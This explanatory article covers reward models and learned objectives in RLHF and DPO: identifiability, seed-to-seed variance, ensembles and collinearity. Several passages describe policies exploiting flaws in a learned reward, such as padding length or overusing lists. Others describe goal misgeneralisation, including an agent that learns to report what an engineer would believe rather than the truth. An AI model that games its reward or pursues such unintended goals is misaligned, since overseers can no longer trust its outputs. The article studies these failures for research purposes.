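# Out-of-distribution behaviour of learned objectives in machine learning

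## What a learned objective is and when it leaves its training data

In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher reward, a number that measures success. Programmers can specify the reward for a board game directly, such as one for a win and zero for a loss. They have no satisfactory formula for how helpful an answer is or how good a summary is, so they derive a standard from data, usually records of what people did or which of two outputs they preferred. A standard of success derived from data is called a learned objective.

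The learned objective stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers want the system to pursue. The two can agree on every case in the data and still differ on new ones, where the learned objective may score a useless output highly or an excellent output poorly. How much they differ depends on the data, the function that developers fit to it, and how strongly they then optimise another system against the learned objective.

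### From comparisons to a reward

For language models, the usual data are comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that people can say which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a collection of judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. A preference dataset is a list of such records, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

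A reward model is a network that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. To fit it, developers need a link between numbers and choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

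loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

A pair adds 0.13 to this sum if the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two points, so pairs in the wrong order dominate the training. The loss contains information only about which of two answers to the same prompt should score higher, as Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and not about whether either answer is good in absolute terms.

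Developers commonly build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces the reward. In the simplest version, the new layer multiplies each feature by a number called its weight and adds up the products. A feature is a measurable property of the case that an objective can depend on. The language model LLaMA 7B provides 4,096 unnamed features. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

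The next stage trains the policy, the system that writes the responses. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure, from comparisons to trained policy, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the same language model before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best policy under this arrangement has a simple form:

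π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β).

Suppose the reference policy π_ref gives two answers the same probability and the reward model scores one two points higher than the other. With β = 1, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 7 times as often as the other, and with β = 0.5, about 55 times as often. The formula has no term for true quality apart from the learned reward, so a two-point error in that reward has the same effect as a real two-point difference in quality.

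Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives the reward in terms of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. DPO uses this expression as the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. DPO therefore still has a reward, but it is implicit in the policy's probabilities.

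Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Given recordings of a skilled driver, it looks for a reward function that would lead an agent pursuing it to drive the same way, whereas imitation learning copies the driving directly. Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF and DPO as inverse reinforcement learning because both infer an objective from evidence about what people want. They add that the inferred reward is not unique, since different assumptions yield different rewards.

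### Quality and length

Take a reward for written answers. The true reward depends on quality alone, and in the training data the better answers also tend to be longer. Zhao describes how this can come about: annotators mark terse answers down because these omit important qualifications, and length becomes a useful predictor of their choices. The answer about Ramaphosa was both the better one and the longer one. A learned reward for this case might be

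r = w_q × quality + w_l × length,

with the true reward at w_l = 0.

Quality here determines the true reward, so it is a causal feature. Length is a spurious feature because it correlates with the true reward in training but does not determine it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are known. Length meets this definition in the example, because two answers of equal quality deserve equal reward whatever their length. But length alone still helps to predict quality, so a fitted reward can easily give it some weight.

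Reward models' scores correlate moderately with answer length. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model judged five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. The chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, averaging 5,343 characters against 4,969. The longest candidate won for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with about 20% expected from a choice that ignored length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.37 and 0.27 for two models of eight billion parameters, the lower figure for a model whose training was meant to remove length bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses independent of their quality. These figures do not prove such a bias, because the longer answers may be better.

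### Rare cases, absent cases and new combinations

The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training data are drawn, together with how often each kind occurs. A case is out of distribution if it is absent from that range or very rare in it. In the quality-and-length example, the cases change but what makes an answer good stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Zhao distinguishes it from concept shift, in which the correct verdict on the same case changes, for instance because a new law has made old advice wrong.

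Cases can be unfamiliar in different ways. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a system that learns to recognise coloured shapes. Red images may be rare in training while yellow and blue ones are plentiful. Blue images may be missing. Or every square may be red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, so a red heart is new even though red things and hearts are both familiar. In the paper's experiments, which covered more than 100,000 trained models, several such shifts at once typically hurt performance more than a single one.

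Checking each feature on its own will miss new combinations of features. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) use a training set of bird photographs that contains waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. The test set adds waterbirds on land. In the more familiar version of this problem, all four groups appear in training but some are scarce. More data of the same kind will eventually include more examples of a scarce group, but never of a missing one.

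Training data can sometimes determine the score of a combination of attributes that the data do not include. If a reward is the sum of a part for quality and a part for length, then shortening an answer changes its score by the same amount whether the answer is good or poor. Data on long good answers, long poor answers and short poor answers therefore fix the score of a short good answer, but data on only long good and short poor answers do not. Mahajan and colleagues prove a result of this type for classifiers whose attributes combine additively, and show that extrapolation is limited to combinations that can be derived from the training combinations by such arithmetic. Without an assumption such as additivity, predictors that match on the training data may disagree on new combinations, as *AnyGoal* (2026) notes for models that predict how a physical environment responds to actions.

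Coverage measures how well the data represent the answers a policy gives. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) divides the policy's probability of giving an answer by the data distribution's probability of that answer, and takes the largest such ratio over all prompts and answers. Suppose a certain style of answer makes up one in 10,000 of the training responses and the trained policy uses it half the time. The ratio for that style is 5,000, and a dataset of 20,000 responses contains about two examples of it. If the style never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite.

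DPO needs better coverage than RLHF. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can reach the best policy only if the ratio is bounded for every possible policy, while RLHF needs it bounded only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. This is because RLHF samples new answers from the current policy and applies the penalty to them. DPO trains only on a fixed dataset, so nothing stops it from raising the probability of answers outside that dataset. Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that no method of choosing answers with an imperfect reward model can, in every case, keep the loss of true reward below a minimum set by coverage and the reward model's error.

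### Why using an objective produces new cases

Developers fit a reward model to answers from one source and then use it to change that source. Its accuracy on past data is therefore a weaker guide to its future accuracy than a weather model's, because forecasts do not alter the weather. For example, if the fitted reward includes a positive weight on length, training makes long answers more probable. The policy then writes answers longer than almost any in the comparisons, and the reward model has to score a kind of text that was rare in its training data. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that predicting well on the distribution of labelled answers does not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimised policy creates.

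Systems that only imitate can also leave their training data. A policy that copies an expert's actions occasionally makes a mistake, lands in a situation the expert never met, and makes more mistakes there. Sun and van der Schaar cite the classical bound, in which the number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε, where ε is the error rate per step on the expert's own situations. If the expert also labels the situations the learner reaches, the growth falls to Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this reduces the number from about 10 mistakes to 0.1, ignoring constants. While an imitator drifts by accident, an optimised policy moves towards whatever the learned objective scores highly, so errors that inflate a case's score make the policy more likely to reach it.

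An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows how much can depend on the answers a policy learns to write. They trained a small Llama model against a published reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and did not change on a multiple-choice test. When they trained the model without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

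### Two senses of "learned objective" and three faults

A learned objective can be an explicit reward function, such as a reward model, or the goal that a trained policy actually pursues. Anyone can test a reward model directly, for example by giving it a padded answer and reading the score, but observers have to infer a policy's goal from its behaviour. Training a policy on a reward function does not ensure that the policy adopts that function as its goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes how the two can differ when another reward function favours similar behaviour in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has elements of both kinds of objective, because its reward is an explicit formula whose values come from the policy itself.

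Three faults can lead to the same bad output. The first is that the data may reflect the wrong objective. Suppose hurried annotators choose whichever answer sounds more confident, so they prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones. A reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly will reward confident wrong answers too, so fitting the data better cannot fix the problem.

The fitted function can also be wrong even when the data are right. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses and unlimited comparisons, all generated from the true reward, in which the policy is too limited to represent that reward exactly. What DPO learns depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Changing these proportions can turn the desired result into its opposite, even though the true reward stays the same.

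Finally, a policy trained on a correct reward may come to pursue something else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained on labels that are never wrong to judge whether computer code is correct. The agent may learn to report whether the code is correct or what the human engineer would say about it. Both behaviours score perfectly in training, but they give different answers on code written to deceive the engineer. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

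Identifying which fault caused a bad output usually requires knowing whether the original annotators would have approved the output and what score the reward function gives it. If the annotators would have approved it, the fault is in the data. If they would have rejected it but the reward function scores it highly, the fault is in the fitted reward function. If the reward function scores it low but the policy skilfully produces it anyway, the policy has learned a different goal.

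## Why training data leave the objective undecided

Suppose every answer in a preference dataset has fewer than 600 words. One reward function scores answers by quality alone, and another also adds a point for every hundred words beyond 600. Both assign the same probability to every recorded choice, so they have the same loss, and more data from the same source will not distinguish them. They differ by ten points on a padded answer of 1,600 words.

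Many reward functions fit the training data equally well, with the same loss, but some of them assign different rewards outside that data. Which one training produces must therefore depend on the network's architecture, its initial parameters, and chance, such as the order in which examples arrive. A mathematical proof can establish that bad candidates exist, but finding out how often training arrives at one requires experiments.

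### What each kind of data cannot detect

A reward is partially identifiable if even unlimited data narrow it down only to a set of candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this set the feasible set. They note that most methods pick an arbitrary member of it and treat it as the true reward.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out the feasible set for many kinds of data. In their setting, an agent takes an action in a state, moves to a next state with some probability, and collects a reward that can depend on both states and the action. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now, with γ between 0 and 1. For each kind of data, they ask which changes to the reward would leave an infinite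 supply of that data unchanged.

One such change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for one room and 0 everywhere else. A robot that enters the room gains a bonus of 9. If it leaves at the next step, it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9. If it stays forever, it loses 1 per step, and the discounted losses also add up to 9. The losses cancel the bonus in both cases, so the shaping gives the robot no net incentive to enter the room and doesn't change which behaviour is best.

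Another change moves reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the true reward is 4 for A and 0 for B. A reward of 100 for A and −96 for B has the same average of 2, so an agent that maximises its expected reward acts the same way under both reward functions.

The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model.

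| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Rewards for unreachable steps; potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches | Rewards for impossible steps; multiplication by a positive number; in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of the rewards |
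| Demonstrations by an expert who favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones | Rewards for unreachable steps; potential shaping; moving reward between the results of an action |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |

Noisy comparisons contain more information than error-free ones. A labeller who never errs always picks the better option, whether it leads by one point or by three. A noisy labeller picks it 73% of the time when it leads by one point and 95% of the time when it leads by three, so the frequencies show how large the lead is. This only works if the noise has exactly the assumed form and every pair comes up many times. Real datasets meet neither condition, so they leave more undecided than the table suggests.

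### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the developers use the reward. It does not matter if every candidate in the feasible set leads to the same result. Skalse and colleagues show that this is usually the case when the aim is to find the best policy in the environment that produced the data.

Error-free comparisons between outcomes show which outcome is better but not by how much. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or a gamble with equal chances of 3 and 0. The gamble is the better choice because it is worth 1.5 on average. The comparisons establish only that 3 beats 1 and 1 beats 0. A learned reward that assigns the outcomes 1.5, 1 and 0 in place of 3, 1 and 0 fits them perfectly, but it makes the gamble worth 0.75, which is less than the guaranteed reward.

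The same ambiguity can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that adding the same constant to a reward model's scores for all answers to a prompt does not change the Bradley–Terry loss. A policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the constant does not affect it. But if developers take the median or minimum of several reward models' scores, and each model has its own constants, the result is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

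A change of environment can also make a harmless ambiguity harmful. In the example with A and B, suppose the probability of A rises from 50% to 60%. The action is now worth 2.4 under the true reward, but 21.6 under the candidate that gives 100 for A and −96 for B, and −17.6 under one that gives −96 for A and 100 for B. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the probabilities of the next state have changed, the feasible set contains a reward that produces any chosen average values for the actions. The theorem covers demonstrations by the experts in the table and requires rewards that can vary with the next state. Skalse and colleagues add that if the new environment consists mostly of states that were out of reach in the old one, the learned reward will depend mainly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in leaning towards some solutions.

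Their test gives a yes or a no: either all candidates are equivalent for the intended use or they are not. Lazzati and Metelli measure how much is at stake. When the use is planning in a new environment, their measure is

min over policies π of [max over feasible rewards r of regret(π, r)],

where the regret is the reward that π loses under r compared with the best policy for r. A value of zero means that a single policy is best for every candidate. A large value means that every policy would do badly if the wrong candidate turned out to be true, and that the developers need more data or must accept weaker guarantees.

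### Recovering a reward from chosen features

The feasible set shrinks if developers fix a list f of d features in advance and leave only their weights w unknown, so that the reward is w·f. Comparisons constrain w only through the differences between the two answers' features. If some non-zero vector v satisfies v·(difference) = 0 for every pair in the data, then w and w + v predict every choice equally well. The weights are unique only if the data include d linearly independent differences, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, this takes at least 4,096 comparisons. If the differences are close to linearly dependent, small changes in the data can change the weights greatly, even though the weights are still unique in principle.

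For demonstrations, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a corresponding condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A single expert leaves one free number per state, because for any choice of long-run state values, some reward explains the expert's behaviour and yields those values. A second expert who pursues the same reward in a different environment or with a different γ can remove this freedom. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features that are linearly independent across all states and actions, it is recoverable when a matrix combining the transition probabilities, the two values of γ and the features has rank 2S + d, where S is the number of states. If some weighted sum of the features is constant, the highest possible rank is one lower, and at that rank the reward is recoverable up to an added constant, which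 does not affect the best policy.

Some rewards cannot be recovered from the behaviour of any number of experts without a restriction to chosen features. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments in which one variable, such as the weather or the stock market, changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. An expert cannot make the weather sunnier, so its actions give no evidence of how much it values sunshine.

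These guarantees assume fixed features. When developers train a whole network, the features change along with the weights, so linear independence is no longer enough to determine the objective.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour elsewhere

In prediction tasks, the same problem is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases in which the most accurate predictor has to use a misleading feature, such as the ink marks that doctors draw around skin lesions they consider cancerous. Identically trained systems should all fail in the same way in those cases, whereas underspecified systems fail in different ways.

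The simplest example given by D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the number of days a person is infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of that number, and the data determine only this growth rate. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, as does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Yet at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first scenario and under 5% in the second. In their simulations, equally good fits predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, depending on the number of infectious days used as the starting value for the fit.

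They found the same pattern in medical data. Using British health records, they built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of genetic variants from groups of highly correlated ones. The predictors were about equally accurate on new British patients, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British patients. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the most accurate predictor for British patients did little to help find one that worked for non-British patients.

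For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues varied the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seed all reached an accuracy of about 75.9% on standard test images, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points. In every application the researchers examined, from image recognition to medical records, systems with matching accuracy on ordinary data behaved differently when tested on deliberately altered or unusual inputs.

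### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, with different seeds for the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles faithfully.

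On held-out data from the training distribution, the reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their mean accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on helpful replies and 91.3% on faithfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 points or less.

The differences appeared when the reward models chose among new answers. In best-of-n selection, a policy writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same Reddit summary.

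| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Some decline down the columns is unavoidable, because a set of 64 summaries is likely to contain several of nearly equal quality. These near-ties cannot explain the gap between the columns, since both groups of reward models were given the same task. Larger models did not agree more often. The smallest models picked the same summary out of 64 in 59% of cases when they shared a pretraining seed and in 30% when they did not.

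The scores followed the same pattern. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points above its average for a single summary. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. A reward model thus overrates the summaries it picks, and models with the same pretraining seed share part of the error.

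Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at regular intervals during reinforcement learning and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rank correlations between reward models fell as training went on, and fell most when the penalty for diverging from the reference policy was small. The correlations were also lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

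Averaging the scores of several reward models would cancel many of their errors if those errors were independent. Eisenstein and colleagues tested averages of five reward models, using a larger reward model as the judge. When a single reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat a summary from the original policy in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% for an average of five models with the same pretraining seed and to 90.0% for five with different seeds. Averaging also reduced the damage from heavy optimisation but did not prevent it. With the smallest reward models, cutting the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for five with different pretraining seeds.

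Averaging the reward models failed where they made the same mistake. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with three of the five reward models, and with the average, about half were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the post. Policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for faithfulness wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because fewer details leave less to get wrong.

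### Ten heads on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much scores vary when even the pretraining is the same. They trained a reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B-IT, a two-billion-parameter language model. Then they attached nine more output layers, or heads, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten heads on the same data. Each head multiplies the same 2,048 features by its own weights.

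They tested the heads on pairs of answers covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. In each of the four collections, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about two points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-point lead raises the probability that an answer is chosen from 50% to 88%. The difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially from head to head, so the heads differed by more than a harmless constant.

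Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation to limited data and the randomness of training, but part of it may simply be due to short training. Fitting one layer to fixed features is logistic regression, which has no separate local minima where different runs could get stuck. They trained the heads for only half a pass through the data, so some heads may have disagreed because their weights were still close to their random starting values. However, the shared network removes the differences in pretraining that mattered most in Eisenstein and colleagues' work, so ten fully separate reward models could disagree more.

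### Whether inductive biases are enough

Neural networks have inductive biases, and it is possible that these keep training away from the worst of the rewards that fit the data.

The seed experiments partly support this view. Even reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed far more often than chance would predict, so training does not select at random from everything that fits the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) found in *Predicting is not Understanding* that image recognition systems with different starting parameters do not always turn out significantly different. To obtain different systems, they added a penalty that pushes each one to respond to different changes in the image. Three systems trained with this penalty gave identical answers to most training and validation questions about photographs while relying on different parts of the picture. The alternatives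 therefore exist, but ordinary training may produce only a few of them.

Variation between seeds understates how much the data leave open. D'Amour and colleagues call their own method a conservative indicator because it does not explore the full range of predictors that fit. Developers cannot always solve the problem by training several systems and keeping the best. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the provable resistance of networks with different seeds to small changes in the input, and compares their results on two test sets. On handwritten digits, the correlation between the two sets was never below 96.6%, so seeds that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

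A more serious difficulty is that an inductive bias can favour the wrong solution. Experiments that vary the random seed measure how much the results differ, and they differ very little when all the systems share the same wrong bias. The growing use of lists in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues is an example of such a shared bias. Agreement between models therefore does not show that they are right, although disagreement is a useful warning sign.

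Much of the bias comes from pretraining, which nobody designed to settle questions of value. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The underlying language models already showed this contrast before any reward training. Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how differently they ranked possible one-word answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also slightly favour text written by their own base model, whichever preference data their developers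 used.

The starting point matters for policies as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained different checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, yet accuracy changed differently across the checkpoints.

Christian and colleagues tested whether more preference data would remove such differences. They trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings, varying the source and amount of data. The inherited difference in values appeared again and was, in their words, "surprisingly durable".

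## How correlated features produce unstable and extreme weights

Weights can be unique and still be poorly determined. If quality and length are almost perfectly correlated in the training data, one pair of weights fits best, but it depends heavily on the few cases where the two features differ slightly. A little noise in those cases can change both weights a lot. Statisticians call this near-exact linear dependence collinearity.

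The effect is easier to derive for least squares than for logistic regression, so suppose that annotators score each answer instead of comparing answers in pairs. Least squares finds the weights that minimise the mean squared difference between predicted and recorded scores.

### Why the two weights are hard to separate

Let q be quality and l length, both standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the n training answers, and let ρ be their correlation. Each recorded score is w_q q + w_l l plus independent noise with variance σ². The reward can be rearranged as

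w_q q + w_l l = (w_q + w_l) × (q + l)/2 + (w_q − w_l) × (q − l)/2.

This turns the problem into one with two new features, half the sum and half the difference of the old ones. The new features are uncorrelated, and their variances are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2. When features are uncorrelated, the estimated weight of each has a variance of σ² divided by n times the variance of the feature. Therefore

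variance of (w_q + w_l) = 2σ²/(n(1 + ρ)),

variance of (w_q − w_l) = 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)).

As ρ approaches 1, the variance of the sum falls to σ²/n, while the variance of the difference grows without limit. Each single weight is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, so its variance is a quarter of the total:

variance of w_q = variance of w_l = σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)).

Almost every answer in the data helps determine the combined weight of quality and length. Only answers that are unusually long or short for their quality help determine how to split that weight between the two, and when the correlation is high, these deviations in length are tiny compared with the noise.

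Logistic regression behaves in much the same way. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) approximates it by a least-squares problem in which a case with predicted probability p has weight p(1 − p). The formulas above therefore hold roughly for comparisons, with q and l replaced by their differences between two answers. The noise variance is at least 4 because the weight is at most 1/4.

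### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 answers, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.999. The true reward depends only on quality, so the true weights are 1 for quality and 0 for the other feature. The sum of the estimated weights has a standard deviation of 0.10, while their difference has a standard deviation of 4.47. Each estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 2.24.

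If the difference comes out one standard deviation too high, the weights are about (3.24, −2.24), and if it comes out one standard deviation too low, they are about (−1.24, 2.24). With normally distributed noise, the difference is off by at least this much in about a third of all datasets. The weight on quality is negative in about a third of all datasets too.

Both rewards look fine on the training distribution. For each reward, the error in the weights adds only about 0.01 to the mean squared error, which is already 1 because of the noise. Both also give the correct score of 3 to an answer three standard deviations above average in quality and length, the point (3, 3). But an equally good answer three standard deviations shorter than average, at (3, −3), gets about 16.4 from one reward and −10.4 from the other, although its true reward is still 3.

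Each coordinate of the point (3, −3) is only moderately unusual, but the combination is far outside the training data. The difference q − l has a standard deviation of 0.045 in that data, and at this point it is 6, or 134 standard deviations.

### Measuring collinearity

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is how many times larger a weight's variance is because its feature is correlated with the others. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives it as 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that a least-squares fit on all the other features explains. With two features, R² is ρ². The VIF in the example is about 500, so annotators would have to score about 50,000 answers to give weights as precise as 100 answers would if quality and length were uncorrelated. The VIF rises steeply only at high correlations, from 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 to 5.3 at 0.9 and 50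 at 0.99.

The condition number, which describes all the features together, is the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix divided by the smallest. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along one of several perpendicular directions. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.999 along the direction in which quality and length rise together and 0.001 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls, so the condition number is 1,999. Some authors use its square root, about 45.

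Quality and length are never this closely correlated in real data. But features can be collinear without any two of them being closely correlated, because one may be nearly a weighted sum of many others. Having a lot of features can be enough. The textbook describes a simulation by the statistician David Freedman in which a regression on some 50 unrelated features, with 100 cases, explained about half the variance of pure noise. By the same arithmetic, if the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B were all unrelated, the others would still explain about 82% of the variance of any one of them in a sample of 5,000 comparisons, giving a VIF of about 5.5. With 50,000 comparisons, the VIF would be about 1.1.

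### What penalties on large weights do

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Ridge regression penalises their squares and minimises

mean squared error + λ(w_q² + w_l²).

Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate along each of the perpendicular directions by eigenvalue/(eigenvalue + λ). With λ = 0.1, this factor is 0.95 for the sum of the weights and 0.0099 for their difference. The true sum and difference are both 1, so with unlimited data ridge regression estimates them as 0.95 and 0.01, which gives weights of about (0.48, 0.47).

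The extreme weights are gone, but length now has almost as much weight as quality, and the short excellent answer at (3, −3) scores about 0.03. The error is also harder to notice, because developers who repeated the fit on new samples would get nearly the same wrong weights each time. With 100 answers, the standard deviation of each weight falls from 2.24 to about 0.05.

*Elliptical Insights* (2013), a paper on the geometry of statistical methods, interprets ridge regression in a way that explains the low score. Ridge regression is equivalent to least squares on the real data plus fictitious observations whose features are uncorrelated and whose outcomes are all zero. For 100 answers and λ = 0.1, it is enough to add one answer of quality 3.16 and average length and another of length 3.16 and average quality, both with a score of 0. Quality and length differ in hardly any of the real answers,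 so the fictitious scores determine what the model predicts when they do.

A weaker penalty makes the weights unstable again. With λ = 0.001 and unlimited data, the weights are (0.75, 0.25), which is closer to the true values, but with 100 answers, each weight still has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Ridge regression is nevertheless an improvement by the usual measure, the expected squared error of the weights, which a small enough penalty always reduces. In the example, λ = 0.1 reduces the total for both weights from 10 to 0.5. Almost all of the remaining error is bias, which cannot be detected by refitting on new samples of the same size.

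The lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights, which sets some of them to exactly zero. With a penalty of 0.2 × (|w_q| + |w_l|) and unlimited data, it keeps quality with a weight of 0.9 and drops length. With 100 answers and normal noise, it keeps quality alone in about half of all datasets, length alone in about a third, and both in the rest. The answer at (3, −3) scores about 2.7 if only quality is kept and −2.7 if only length is. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) notes more generally that the lasso may fail to tell an irrelevant feature from a relevant one that is highly correlated with it.

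Statisticians had long observed that the lasso tends to keep one feature from a correlated group. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, give what they believe is the first proof of this. In their setting, the outcome depends on an unobserved quantity and on a weaker, independent feature. The data contain the weaker feature and two noisy copies of the unobserved quantity. As the sample grows and the copies become more alike, the lasso almost always selects one copy first and the weaker feature second, and each copy is equally likely to be the one selected. This does little harm to prediction in their setting because both copies are equally good, but it would matter if one of the correlated features were quality and the other length.

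Their result also shows that stability selection, a common check, can mislead. It repeats the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that the lasso selects most often. If ten features are near-copies, the lasso selects each one in only about a tenth of the fits. In a simulation with 200 cases and 100 features, it selected each of ten such copies less often than many features with much weaker effects, although any one copy would have been the best single predictor. Faletto and Bien instead count how often the lasso selects any member of the group. This shows that the group matters, but it doesn't identify which member determines the true reward.

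### Errors that survive unlimited data

Sampling noise shrinks as data accumulate. An error in the form of the model does not, and collinearity magnifies it too.

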